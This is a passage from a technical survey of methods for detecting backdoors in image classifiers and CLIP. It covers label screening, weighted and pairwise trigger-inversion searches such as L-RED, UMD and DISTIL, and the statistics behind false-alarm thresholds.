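A shortlist of targets would also shorten the search for label-specific backdoors. Ten targets with 1,282 possible sources each make 12,820 pairs, which would take about two days to search instead of 278. But the target of such a backdoor may not stand out in the final layer. Yu and colleagues' benchmark contains universal backdoors and "all-to-all" backdoors, in which the trigger moves every class to a different label. DFBScanner detected all 120 all-to-all models, but ranking the labels is of little use there because every label is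 a target. These results provide little evidence about backdoors with a single source and a single target.

Attackers can also evade final-layer tests, apparently with a smaller loss of performance than when they evade K-Arm's logit test. Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on two sets of models trained to keep the final layer looking normal. Detection fell to 65% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on GTSRB in the first set, and to 12% and 2.5% in the second. The models lost only one to three percentage points of accuracy, though the trigger also became eight to nine points less reliable in the second set. Fields and colleagues found something similar on GTSRB, where hiding the high average weight reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8%. Hiding it also left an odd pattern in the target label's row of weights that was easy to see in a plot.

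*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a related detector that feeds random feature lists into the last part of the network, known as the head, instead of measuring its weights. It then looks for a label that attracts unusually strong responses. The idea is that a backdoor enlarges the target label's region of feature space, so random points are more likely to land in it. HTell took 12.69 milliseconds per model, detected 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored models, and wrongly flagged 2.11% of more than 700 clean ones.

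HTell is closely related to the average-weight test. For networks with ReLU features, it draws each feature at random between 0 and 1, with an average of one half. If the head is a single layer, the average logit of label i over many such lists is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j} W_{i,j} + b_i$$

This is half the row sum that the average-weight test uses, plus the bias. HTell can therefore also detect a backdoor that raises only the bias. It can handle heads with several layers, where a label's score depends on more than the last layer's weights. DFBScanner did worst on such networks, finding only 66% of the backdoors in one small CIFAR-10 network.

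A defender could combine these screens with K-Arm's logit rule and keep any label that at least one of them selects. If two screens each missed 5% of targets independently, together they would miss 0.25%. The real figure would probably be higher, because the screens all depend on the same effect of training on stamped images, so a backdoor that leaves a weak trace in one may well do so in the others.

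### One perturbation for 1,000 labels

CLIP works with text descriptions of the labels, so its final layer has no fixed row of weights for each label. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) instead find the target label by computing a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. This requires only one optimisation, and the defender doesn't have to choose a target label for it.

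The method goes as follows.

1. Write a text description for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels and let the model classify a set of clean images.
2. Compute one perturbation that causes errors on as many of the images as possible.
3. Add it to all of the images and classify them again.
4. Pick the label whose share of the predictions has risen most.
5. Run trigger inversion for that label only.

In the later conference version, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) give an objective for the perturbation r, taken from an earlier attack on CLIP:

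$$\max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big[ \max_{k \ne y} \text{sim}(x + r, k) - \text{sim}(x + r, y) \Big]$$

Here y is the correct label of image x, sim is the similarity between the model's representations of the image and of a label's description, and ε limits the size of the change. The inner maximum runs over all the wrong labels, so the optimiser can push the images towards whichever is easiest to reach. In a backdoored model, that tends to be the target label, because the backdoor has already made it easier to reach.

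Sun and colleagues tested six attacks on CLIP, all with "mushroom" as the target. The table shows how much the share of predictions rose for the target and for the next label.

| Attack | Rise for "mushroom" (percentage points) | Next label | Rise for that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 97.23 | agaric | 2.13 |
| Blended | 61.06 | doormat | 4.76 |
| BadNet | 39.93 | echidna | 23.28 |
| SIG | 37.40 | agaric | 17.59 |
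| WaNet | 26.38 | agaric | 25.99 |
| BadEncoder | 4.20 | pillow | 0.58 |

This BadCLIP is a different attack from the one of the same name in the CLIP-Inspector experiments.

The target ranked first in all six cases, so the defence needed only one trigger inversion instead of up to 1,000. But six models is a small sample, and all six had the same target. Sun and colleagues also tested the whole defence on BadCLIP models with "banana", "lemon" and "ski" as targets. It reduced the trigger's success rate from at least 97% to between 1% and 1.5%, which suggests that it identified those targets too.

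With WaNet, which warps the image slightly, the target label scored only 0.39 points higher than "agaric". An agaric is a kind of mushroom, so choosing it by mistake might have done little harm. Sun and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that the method would find a similar label if the attacker's target were not among the 1,000 candidates. A defender could guard against a wrong first choice by inverting triggers for the top five labels, which is still 200 times fewer than all 1,000.

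A defender can't tell from the size of the rise whether a model has a backdoor. In the BadNet model, "echidna", a label unrelated to the attack, rose by 23 points, while in the BadEncoder model the true target rose by only 4. A clean model could easily have a label that rises more than the real target does in a backdoored one, so the defender needs trigger inversion to tell the two apart. The method is also unlikely to find a label-specific backdoor, because a backdoor that works on only one class in 1,000 does little to help a perturbation that has to work on all of them.

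## Avoiding a separate search for every source-target pair

Screens that rank labels for the whole model tend to miss backdoors with a single source label, which leaves the defender with N(N − 1) pairs to search. When Wang and colleagues introduced the pair search, they wrote that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could cut the extra computation from a factor of N to a factor of log N. On the YouTube Face model, this would shorten the search from 278 days to a little over two. They didn't describe the algorithm and left its evaluation to future work.

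### Why halving the sources fails

A straightforward binary search takes one target label at a time. It splits the possible sources in half, searches for a trigger on each half separately, and keeps the half with the smaller trigger. Repeating this 11 times narrows 1,282 possible sources to one.

Searching for one trigger across several sources at once resembles pooled blood testing, in which a laboratory mixes many samples and tests them individually only if the mixture is positive. But the trigger must succeed on 99% of the images, so one clean source can be enough to make it large, whereas a blood pool tests positive if any sample is infected.

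If a group of 641 sources contains only one true source, flipping the whole group takes a large change, just as in a universal search when the backdoor is label-specific. The other half of the sources needs a change of about the same size, so choosing between the halves is close to random. Even in a group of two sources, the planted trigger flips only half of the images.

Lowering the success requirement doesn't solve this. With 20 images per person, the group has 12,820 images, and the planted trigger flips only the 20 images of one source person. If a defender searches for a trigger that flips any 20 images, a very small change may be enough even in a clean model, because it can flip the 20 that already look most like the target person. The objective has to reward flipping all the images of one source person more than flipping the same number spread across many people.

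### One search per target, with a weight for each source

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, built a detector around an objective of this kind. It runs one optimisation per target label, using images of all the other classes, and adjusts how much each source counts. It looks for faint changes to the whole image instead of patches, so it adds a perturbation v to every image and measures its size by the L2 norm. For each target label, the problem is

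$$\min_{v,\,w} \; \|v\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q = \sum_{s} w_s \, q_s(v) \ge \pi, \quad \sum_{s} w_s = 1, \quad w_s \ge 0$$

Here, s runs over all labels except the target, q_s(v) is the share of source s's images that v sends to the target, and w_s is that source's weight. The required share π is 0.9.

This is a search for a universal backdoor when the weights are equal, and for a single source-target pair when one source has all the weight. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so if any set of weights reaches 90%, at least one source also reaches 90% by itself. The exact solution is therefore the smallest perturbation that any of the N − 1 pair searches could find for that target.

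The algorithm tries to find the right source without solving the pairs one by one.

1. Start with v = 0 and equal weights.
2. Change v by a small step that raises the target's log-probability, averaged over the sources according to their weights.
3. Stop if Q has reached 90%.
4. Otherwise, give more weight to the sources whose images flip most often, and repeat from step 2.

It would be simplest to put all the weight on the leading source in step 4. But in the first few steps, a clean source may happen to lead. The search would then continue on that source alone and end with a large perturbation, and the defender would miss the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues therefore shift the weights gradually, using a softmax:

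$$w_s = \frac{\exp(q_s / T)}{\sum_{c} \exp(q_c / T)}, \qquad T = -\ln Q$$

The temperature T keeps the weights nearly equal when it is high and concentrates them on the leading sources when it is low. Because T depends on Q, it falls as the perturbation starts to work.

| Weighted share of images flipped (Q) | Temperature (T) | Weight of a source whose images all flip, compared with one whose images never do |
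|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 0.69 | 4.2 times |
| 80% | 0.22 | 88 times |

In an earlier version, Xiang and colleagues adjusted the weights by gradient ascent together with the perturbation. Small steps left the weights almost equal, and large steps gave clean sources too much weight. A defender who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor can't tell which step size is right.

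### The test on CIFAR-10

Xiang and colleagues trained 60 backdoored models and 10 clean ones on CIFAR-10. Half of the backdoors used a faint pattern across the whole image, and the other half changed four pixels in one colour channel. The attacks had one, three or nine source labels. A detection counted only if the detector also identified the correct target.

They compared L-RED with their earlier method, which optimises a perturbation for every pair, and with a version of L-RED whose weights were fixed at equal values, which amounts to assuming a universal backdoor. Both of these searches used 8 images per class.

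| Method | One source | Three sources | Nine sources | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
| Equal weights | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| L-RED, 8 images per class | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| L-RED, 2 images per class | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9 of 10 |

L-RED found all 60 backdoors with 8 images per class and 56 of them with 2 images per class. The search with equal weights did well only when every class was a source.

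The pairwise search did badly because it had too few images. When a run uses only 8 images from one class, a small perturbation can often get them all classified as the target even if the pair is clean, so the backdoored pair is hard to distinguish. An L-RED run uses 72 images from nine classes. Its slow shift in weights probably helps too, because an exact solution to its problem would return the smallest pairwise perturbation for each target and so have the same weakness as the pairwise search.

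The 20 tested models with one source label cover only two source-target pairs. The source was always "plane", and the target was "truck" for the faint pattern and "car" for the four-pixel change.

### Where the time saving comes from

For N classes, L-RED needs N optimisations instead of N(N − 1), but each uses more images. With 8 images per class, the pairwise search on CIFAR-10 runs 90 optimisations on 8 images each, while L-RED runs 10 on 72 images each. Running one step of every optimisation therefore processes 720 images in total with either method.

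For the models with the faint pattern and one source, the pairwise search took 480 seconds on average and L-RED took 562. With 2 images per class, L-RED processes a quarter as many images per step (180 instead of 720), and its time fell by about the same factor, to 136 seconds.

With n images per class, the pairwise method and L-RED both process N(N − 1)n images per step, and L-RED is faster only because it can work with a smaller n. This advantage grows with the number of labels, because each L-RED run uses (N − 1)n images and n can be as low as 1 when there are many classes. On a 100-label CIFAR-100 model, L-RED used one image per class and took less than 3 hours on one GPU, while the pairwise method takes several days, according to Xiang and colleagues.

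Even with n reduced to 1, the work grows with the square of N. A model with 1,000 labels has ten times as many targets as the CIFAR-100 model and ten times as many images in each run. With the same network and image size, the search could take up to 300 hours. Using a random batch of sources at each step would be faster, but most batches would not include the right source if there is only one in a thousand.

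### A single source among hundreds

The weights may also fail to settle on the right source when there are many labels. The temperature falls only when Q rises, and Q can stay low if the planted trigger affects just one source.

In a simplified case, the perturbation flips every image of some sources and none of the others. If one of nine sources flips, Q starts at 11%. Applying the two formulas repeatedly raises that source's weight to about 18%, where it stops. If two flip, their combined weight starts at 22% and rises to over 99%. In general, the weights concentrate only if the perturbation flips more than about 19% of the sources. Below that, the optimiser has to enlarge the perturbation until it affects other classes too.

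L-RED still found all 20 CIFAR-10 backdoors that had one source class, probably because the triggers also worked on some classes the attacker had not chosen, which Xiang and colleagues call collateral damage. In the models with the four-pixel change from "plane" to "car", "plane" received by far the largest weight on average. "Bird" and "ship" also received some weight, and the trigger affected these two classes more than the others.

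The attacks stamped the trigger only on images of the source classes. Attackers can prevent most collateral damage by also stamping the trigger on images of other classes and leaving their labels correct, as in the TrojAI models. L-RED might then miss a single source class even when it is one of only nine.

In the YouTube Face model, 19% of the possible sources is about 245 people, so a trigger for one person would have to work on that many others before the weights concentrated. Xiang and colleagues didn't test such a case. Their CIFAR-100 attack had 15 sources out of a possible 99, and their GTSRB attack had 12 out of 42. They tested one backdoored and one clean model for each dataset and classified all four correctly.

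A defender could lower the temperature sooner, but this would increase the risk of settling on a wrong source. The defender could instead apply the weights to groups of about five sources, so that a single true source makes up 20% of its group. This group test would work and would require about a fifth as many runs as searching every pair, but it would save far less than the factor of log N would suggest.

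### Patches

L-RED searches only for faint perturbations. Xiang and colleagues suggest extending it to patches by adding the same weights to the search for a mask and pattern, but they leave this to future work.

Label-specific backdoors may be especially common when the trigger is a visible object. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, point out that such a trigger has to look natural. A bird in the sky goes unnoticed in classes whose images show the sky, but not in classes of underwater scenes. It is hard to find an object that suits every class, so an attacker who wants to avoid notice may have to use only a few source classes.

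Their detector searches every pair, but simplifies each search by fixing the mask. It places a square of a given width somewhere in the image, optimises only the colours inside it, and records the largest share of source images that it can get the model to classify as the target. It repeats this for several widths, such as 5 and 6 pixels in a 32-pixel image, and averages the shares. A backdoored pair should have a high average even for small squares, because part of a planted object is often enough to activate the backdoor.

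With two widths, this takes 2N(N − 1) runs, so it doesn't reduce the number of searches. But fixing the size could make group tests easier. If one of ten sources in a group is the attacker's, a small square could flip about 10% of the group's images, while it might flip almost none in a clean group.

The detector's objective would also suit a group of source classes. It sums the target label's probability over the images, so an image that doesn't flip to the target reduces the total by at most 1. The cross-entropy loss in Neural Cleanse has no upper limit for each image. When most images in a group come from clean sources, their losses dominate, and the optimisation mostly goes towards flipping them.

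### Attacks that use many pairs at once

Some backdoors have several target labels. For example, the same trigger might change cats to dogs, ships to lorries and birds to frogs. In an all-to-all attack, every label is a target, so no clean label is left to serve as a reference. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave many labels in one model their own triggers. On GTSRB, their outlier test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels were targets, although the inversion still recovered the triggers.

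Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, address attacks in which one trigger works on any number of source labels, each with its own target. Their method inverts a trigger for every source-target pair, then tests each trigger on all the other pairs. The transferability from pair a to pair b is the share of images from b's source that end up with b's target label when stamped with the trigger found for a:

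$$T_{ab} = P\big(f(x \text{ stamped with the trigger for } a) = t_b\big), \qquad x \text{ from class } s_b$$

If the trigger recovered for cats and dogs is close to the planted one, it should also make the classifier label ships as lorries, whereas a natural feature such as a dog's nose shouldn't. Xiang and colleagues prove that, if the attack and the inversion are both perfect, the trigger recovered for a backdoored pair transfers at least as well to another backdoored pair as to a clean one.

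The method then looks for a set A of pairs whose triggers transfer well within the set and poorly outside it. It maximises

$$H(A) = \min_{a \in A} \frac{\sum_{b \in A,\, b \ne a} (T_{ab} + T_{ba})}{2(|A| - 1)} \; - \; \max_{c \notin A} \frac{\sum_{a \in A} T_{ac}}{|A|}$$

The first term is the average transferability of the set's weakest member to and from the others. The second is the average transferability from the set to the outside pair it affects most. Without the second term, the search would tend to pick only the two pairs with the best mutual transferability.

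Trying every possible set would take far too long. The algorithm starts with two pairs whose triggers transfer well to each other, then repeatedly adds the pair that gives the highest H, without repeating a source. It stops at N pairs and returns the best set it has found. The algorithm returns a set even for a clean model, so a final step checks whether the triggers in the set are unusually small.

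### How well transferability works

Xiang and colleagues tested 280 backdoored models on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The attacks ranged from universal backdoors to random all-to-all assignments. The table shows the share of backdoored models each method detected, averaged over attack types.

| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMD | 91% | 91% | 85% |
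| K-Arm | 74% | 87% | 77% |
| Neural Cleanse | 31% | 42% | 30% |

UMD wrongly flagged 10% of the clean models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 20% on Imagenette. The researchers set K-Arm's size threshold so that it flagged 5% of clean models, using models they knew to be clean or backdoored, which a real defender would usually not have. Even with this advantage, K-Arm detected only 45% of the all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, while UMD detected 95%. K-Arm did slightly better than UMD on universal backdoors, detecting all of them on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, where UMD detected 90% and 95%.

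In a further experiment on ten clean CIFAR-10 models, using transferability reduced false detections. When the researchers reverse-engineered a trigger for every class pair and looked only for unusually small ones, they flagged all ten models, because each had at least one pair with a small natural trigger. Using transferability only as a second check on the small triggers flagged six models. UMD, which searches for a whole set of pairs, flagged one.

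UMD needs at least two backdoored pairs that share a trigger. When Xiang and colleagues tested it on ten models with a single backdoored pair, it still detected eight, because the trigger also caused images from some other classes to be misclassified as the target (collateral damage). In several cases, the success rate for these other classes was above 80%.

UMD probably does worse when the attacker prevents this. In TrojAI round 4, each trigger works on one source-target pair, and a model has at most two triggers. In *DISTIL*'s comparison of detectors, where guessing would give about 50% accuracy, UMD scored 56.9% on round 4 and 48.6% on round 11, which has similar triggers and up to 130 classes.

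### The cost of comparing pairs with pairs

UMD doesn't reduce the number of inversions, and it adds a comparison for every ordered pair of source-target pairs. With N classes, there are P = N(N − 1) source-target pairs, so UMD computes P(P − 1) transferability values.

| | 10 labels | 43 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers to invert | 90 | 1,806 | 999,000 |
| Transferability values | 8,010 | 3,259,830 | 998,000,001,000 |
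| Combinations of a trigger and a source class | 900 | 77,658 | 999,000,000 |

The last row is the better guide to the computation, because the model's predictions on one class's images stamped with one trigger give the transferability to every target at once. The computation therefore grows with the cube of N, while the number of values grows with the fourth power. For 1,000 labels with 10 images each, the model would still have to classify about 10 billion stamped images. Storing all the values at four bytes each would take about 4 terabytes.

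At small N, the inversions take most of the time. Xiang and colleagues report about 0.3 hours per model for CIFAR-10, 2.5 for GTSRB and 4.3 for Imagenette on one GPU, or 12, 5 and 172 seconds per pair. CIFAR-10 and Imagenette both have ten labels, but Imagenette takes longer because its images are 224 pixels wide instead of 32. At 172 seconds per pair, the inversions for a full ImageNet model would take more than five years, before any comparison of triggers.

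Xiang and colleagues did not build a way to reduce the computation for larger N, but they suggest that K-Arm's warm-up or L-RED's weights could speed up the inversions. L-RED would also reduce the comparisons, because it returns one trigger per target and its weights indicate the likely source. For 1,000 labels, this would leave 1,000 candidate pairs and cut the number of transferability values to 999,000, about a millionth of the original number. But L-RED's weights may not concentrate when each target has only one source, as in an all-to-all attack.

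UMD worked slightly better with fewer images per class than the 10 that Xiang and colleagues used by default, as long as there was more than one. A trigger that has to work on many images tends to pick up real features of the target class, and these transfer between clean pairs with the same target. Using fewer images therefore saves some time without the loss of accuracy seen in the pairwise search on CIFAR-10.

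### Keeping one partner for each label

A simpler way to avoid N(N − 1) full searches is to choose one partner for each label and ignore the rest. Molina-Coronado (2024), in *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, does this for models that many participants train together. Each participant trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a central server, so a malicious participant can insert a backdoor. In this defence, honest participants invert triggers themselves and retrain the model to ignore them.

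For each source label s, the method keeps the target t′ with the lowest combined loss:

$$t' = \arg\min_{t \ne s} \big[\, L_{\text{backdoor}}(s \to t) + L_{\text{clean}}(s) \,\big]$$

The first loss is low when the model labels stamped images of s as t. The second measures how well the model classifies unstamped images of s. For a given model, the second loss is the same for every t, so it does not affect the choice of t.

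The first loss depends on a trigger for each target, so the formula as written requires at least a rough trigger for all N(N − 1) pairs. If a participant makes these with a few optimisation steps, the method in effect pre-selects one target per source. If the triggers start blank, the method picks the label with the second-highest probability on clean images, much like K-Arm's pre-screening with a very strict cutoff. Either way, only N pairs get a full search.

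Keeping one candidate target per source class is enough to find a universal backdoor, because the defender can find the same target from any source. If the backdoor affects only one source, the defender can find its target only from that source, and the search can easily select a natural trigger for a similar class instead.

Molina-Coronado tested the defence on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which have ten labels each. When the participants' MNIST data had different mixes of digits, the defence reduced the success rate of two attacks from 99% to 6.4% and 4.2%. These figures measure the whole defence, including the retraining, so they are weak evidence of how often the heuristic picks the attacker's target.

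*DISTIL* takes the opposite approach in its faster version, pairing each target only with the class least similar to it. The full version reconstructs a trigger for every pair. *DISTIL* measures similarity by the angle between the two classes' average features in the layer before the last. The rationale is that if a trigger can move images from the least similar class to the target, the model must have an especially strong shortcut to that target.

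This reduces the number of reconstructions from N(N − 1) to N. The average time per model fell from 2.1 to 0.07 hours on TrojAI round 4, and from 14.4 to 0.2 hours on round 11. A model with 1,000 labels would take at least 35 days with the full version and about an hour and a half with the fast one, extrapolating from 130 labels.

According to *DISTIL*, the fast version is as accurate as the full one. This is plausible for universal backdoors, which work on the least similar class as well as on any other, but more surprising for label-specific ones. If an attacker picks one source at random in a model with 130 labels, the chance that the fast version tests that source is less than 1%. When it misses the source, it has to rely on collateral damage, which the attacker can reduce. An attacker who knows the rule can also avoid using the least similar class as the source.

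### Reading all the pairs from the last layers

In *FREEEAGLE*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues cover every source-target pair without inverting an image trigger for any of them. They split the network into a first part that extracts features and a last part that turns the features into label probabilities. In a backdoored model, the last part has to give the trigger's features priority over those of the source class. They expect this to slightly raise the target label's probability on the source class's features, even when no trigger is present.

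The procedure needs no images. For each label, it optimises an artificial set of features to maximise the probability that the last part of the network assigns to that label. It then records the probabilities of all the other labels in one row of an N × N table, where N is the number of labels. An unusually high entry suggests a possible source-target pair. For 1,000 labels, the defender runs 1,000 optimisations through a few layers and gets values for all 999,000 pairs.

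K-Arm's pre-screening checks the logits of real images for the same kind of trace. Fu and colleagues argue that the trace appears less reliably in real images because feature quality varies from one image to the next. The differences are small in either case. For example, the target label might have a probability of 0.01 while other labels have probabilities around 0.00001.

Fu and colleagues report that the method detects both universal and label-specific backdoors and outperforms some detectors that use clean images. A defender could also invert triggers only for the table's highest entries. At 14.6 seconds per pair, the top 1,000 pairs of the YouTube Face model would take about four hours. Many of those pairs would probably be very similar classes, as with K-Arm's pre-screening.

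## Deciding from an incomplete search

After any of these shortcuts, the defender has finished triggers for only a few labels or pairs and has to decide whether the smallest one indicates a backdoor. Neural Cleanse compares each trigger with those of the model's other labels. A shortened search finishes only the triggers that already looked small, so those triggers are a poor guide to what is normal for the model.

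Adding the unfinished triggers to the comparison doesn't help, because triggers shrink during optimisation. An unfinished trigger's size partly reflects how early its run stopped, and almost any finished trigger could look small beside it.

### Comparing with labels chosen at random

The anomaly index that Neural Cleanse uses to flag labels compares each trigger size s_i with the median size s̃:

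$$A_i = \frac{|s_i - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{median}_j\,|s_j - \tilde{s}|}$$

The median in the denominator is the median absolute deviation. For a normal distribution, multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. The cut-off for flagging a label is 2. A few extreme values hardly affect a median, so the test works as long as most labels are clean.

An example shows why Wang and colleagues finish the search for 100 random labels as well as the 100 that pre-selection picks. Suppose the trigger sizes of 1,283 labels follow a normal distribution, except for a target label with an anomaly index of 3.91, and pre-selection keeps exactly the 100 smallest triggers. The indices then depend on which labels are used to calculate the median and the spread.

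| Labels used for comparison | Index of the target | Typical index of the smallest clean trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random labels | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 100 selected labels | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Both groups together | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The selected labels all come from the low end of the distribution, so their trigger sizes are close together. Even a clean label looks extreme against this narrow spread. Pooling the two groups instead lowers the median so far that the target barely stands out.

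On the YouTube Face model, the target's index was almost the same in the short search as in the full one, so Wang and colleagues probably took the median and spread from the random labels alone. The close match is partly luck, because with 100 random labels the estimated spread is typically off by about 12%, which could move an index of 3.9 down to 3.5 or up to 4.4.

If the two searches used nearly the same median and spread, they should have flagged nearly the same clean labels, but the full search flagged 23 and the short search only 9. The early ranking probably dropped most of the others, even though their final triggers were among the smallest in the model. This suggests that the early cut was less reliable than its success with the target implies.

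### A fixed size threshold

K-Arm compares the size of the smallest trigger it finds with a fixed threshold, which is 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet models. It doesn't compare labels with each other, so labels with unfinished searches don't distort the decision.

The difficulty is choosing the threshold. Shen and colleagues tried five values from 100 to 500 on 40 TrojAI models, 20 of them clean. They knew which models had backdoors, whereas a defender with a single downloaded model doesn't know whether it has one. Twenty clean models are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, since a threshold that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true rate as high as 14%.

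A threshold on trigger size doesn't carry over well to other images or attacks. A trigger of size 300 covers 0.6% of a 224 × 224 pixel image but 29% of a 32 × 32 pixel one. Trigger size also varies between models that take the same size of image. Neural Cleanse recovered triggers of size 311 and 574 from the two backdoored VGG-Face models, which both take 224 × 224 pixel images. A threshold of 350 would catch the first model and miss the second, unless K-Arm's optimiser found a smaller trigger.

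The threshold also depends on how many labels the search covers and how long it runs. If a threshold gives false alarms on 5% of clean models with 25 labels, it would do so on 87% of those with 1,000 labels, assuming each clean label has the same independent chance of falling below it. A longer search also makes clean labels more likely to fall below the threshold. Shen and colleagues partly blame Neural Cleanse's false alarms on its exhaustive search, which optimises clean labels so heavily that it finds many small natural triggers.

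Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, propose a statistic whose threshold doesn't depend on image size. For a model with two classes, they find the smallest change that makes the model misclassify one image, then test that change on other images of the same class. The expected transferability (ET) is the probability that a change found for one random image also works on another. It equals

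$$\text{ET} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}})$$

where P_both is the probability that the changes for two random images each work on the other image, and P_neither the probability that neither does. With a backdoor, the trigger works on nearly every image, so ET is close to 1. In a clean model, most changes don't transfer, so ET should be below one half.

This rule tests each class separately, and Xiang and colleagues also apply it to models with more than two classes. However, it requires a separate optimisation for every image, and the chance of a false alarm still grows with the number of classes.

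### A p-value for the smallest trigger

L-RED, the method that searches all sources of a target at once, accounts for the number of labels directly. Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal r of each perturbation's size, so that small perturbations give large values. They leave out the largest value, r_max, and fit a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution for positive numbers, to the rest. If G(r) is the fitted probability that a clean candidate's value is at most r, the p-value for M candidates is

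$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^M$$

If the candidates are independent, G(r_max)^M is the probability that all M clean values are at or below r_max. The p-value is therefore the chance that a clean model would produce at least one value this extreme. L-RED reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05.

For example, if G(r_max) is 0.9999, p is 0.1% with 10 candidates but 9.5% with 1,000. The same perturbation would count as a backdoor only in the model with 10 candidates.

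In L-RED's tests on GTSRB, p was about 3 in a billion for the backdoored model and 0.15 for the clean one. On CIFAR-100, p was too small for the computer to represent for the backdoored model and 0.55 for the clean one. These gaps are wide enough that a much larger M would not close them, but they come from only one backdoored and one clean model per dataset.

L-RED finishes searching every label before it fits G. After a shortened search, G would have to be fitted to random labels, as in Neural Cleanse. A sample of 100 provides little direct evidence about events with a probability of 5 in 100,000, so the result would depend heavily on whether the gamma distribution is accurate that far into the tail.

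Leaving out suspicious values can also bias G. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, search all N(N − 1) source-target pairs. Up to N − 1 of these can belong to one backdoor, so they leave out the N − 1 largest values. In a clean model, this removes ordinary values from the upper tail. A distribution fitted to the remaining values would be too narrow, and the largest value would look abnormal. Their solution is to fit the distribution on condition that r is below the smallest omitted value, c:

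$$g(r \mid r < c) = \frac{g(r)}{G(c)}$$

Here g is the density of the full distribution, which is then used to compute the p-value. With this correction, the main detector raised no false alarms on 25 clean CIFAR-10 models.

Omitting too few values causes the opposite problem. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021), which covers classifiers of 3D point sets, notes that a backdoor with several sources can produce several abnormal values. If the defender omits only the largest, the others remain in the fit and can hide the backdoor.

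A defender who completes the search only for pre-selected labels could try a similar correction by fitting the distribution conditional on a label having passed pre-selection. This would be harder because pre-selection is based on trigger size early in the search, which only partly predicts the final size.

### How false alarms grow

In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values are more than two standard deviations below the mean. A cut-off of 2 would therefore flag about 29 of 1,283 clean labels on the small side, close to the 23 that Neural Cleanse flagged in its full search. The table shows what this means for a whole model if the candidates are independent.

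| Candidates | Clean models with at least one label or pair flagged at a cut-off of 2 | Tail probability per test for 5% false alarms overall | Matching cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 5 in 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 43 | 63% | 1.2 in 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | Nearly all | 5 in 100,000 | 3.9 |
| 999,000 | Nearly all | 5 in 100 million | 5.3 |

For the 1,283 labels of the YouTube Face model, the corresponding cut-off is 3.94, so the true target, at 3.91, would have fallen just below it. A larger search therefore makes weak backdoors harder to detect, even when the defender has time to finish it.

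The stricter cut-off also depends on a fair estimate of the spread. In the earlier example, if the defender used only the 100 selected labels for comparison, about 72% of clean models, instead of 5%, would exceed 3.94.

Real trigger sizes don't closely follow a normal distribution. In the clean version of the YouTube Face model, Wang and colleagues found no label with an index above 2, although a normal distribution would give about 29. Sizes can't fall below zero, so if the median is less than two standard deviations above zero, the test can't flag any label for having an unusually small trigger.

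Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, found many more false alarms when they ran Neural Cleanse on clean models. It wrongly reported a backdoor in 43% of them on CIFAR-10, 33% on GTSRB, 47% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on TinyImageNet. The rate was highest on TinyImageNet, which has the most labels, but that figure comes from only 10 models. Across the four datasets, the rate didn't rise steadily with the number of labels.

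MM-BD, the detector proposed in the same paper, had false alarm rates of 13%, 10%, 0% and 0% on the same four datasets. For each label, it searches for an input image with the largest possible logit margin. It then calculates a p-value much like L-RED's, with N − 1 as the exponent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the p-value, because the two detectors also measure different quantities.

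### Counting candidates after screening

If pre-screening reduces 1,000 labels to 20, the defender has to decide whether to set M to 20 or 1,000. With M = 20, each test can use a tail-probability threshold of 2.6 in 1,000, about 50 times as high as with M = 1,000.

The smaller number is right if the screen's results are unrelated to the trigger sizes of clean labels. The 20 labels are then like a random sample, and the other 980 could not have caused a false alarm.

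Pre-selection is different because it picks labels for their small triggers. If it keeps the 20 labels with the smallest triggers out of 1,000, the smallest trigger in the model is always among them, and using M = 20 would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 92%. M should stay at 1,000, and G should be estimated from labels chosen before any pre-selection.

K-Arm's logit screen is probably somewhere in between. When it screens label pairs, it tends to keep those with small natural triggers, so counting only the remaining pairs would be too lenient. Counting all the original pairs is safer but makes a real backdoor harder to detect. A defender with clean reference models could avoid the choice by applying the same screen to them and recording the smallest trigger among the remaining pairs in each model.

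K-Arm uses a fixed threshold. But pre-screening changes which clean labels K-Arm optimises, so a threshold tuned without pre-screening may give a different false alarm rate when pre-screening is used.

### When labels are not independent

The p-value formula treats the candidates as independent, but they all belong to the same network, and similar classes share features. Pairs with the same target are especially likely to behave alike. In their 2019 experiments, Xiang and colleagues found that classes with high collateral damage needed perturbations of nearly the same size as those needed for the attacker's source class.

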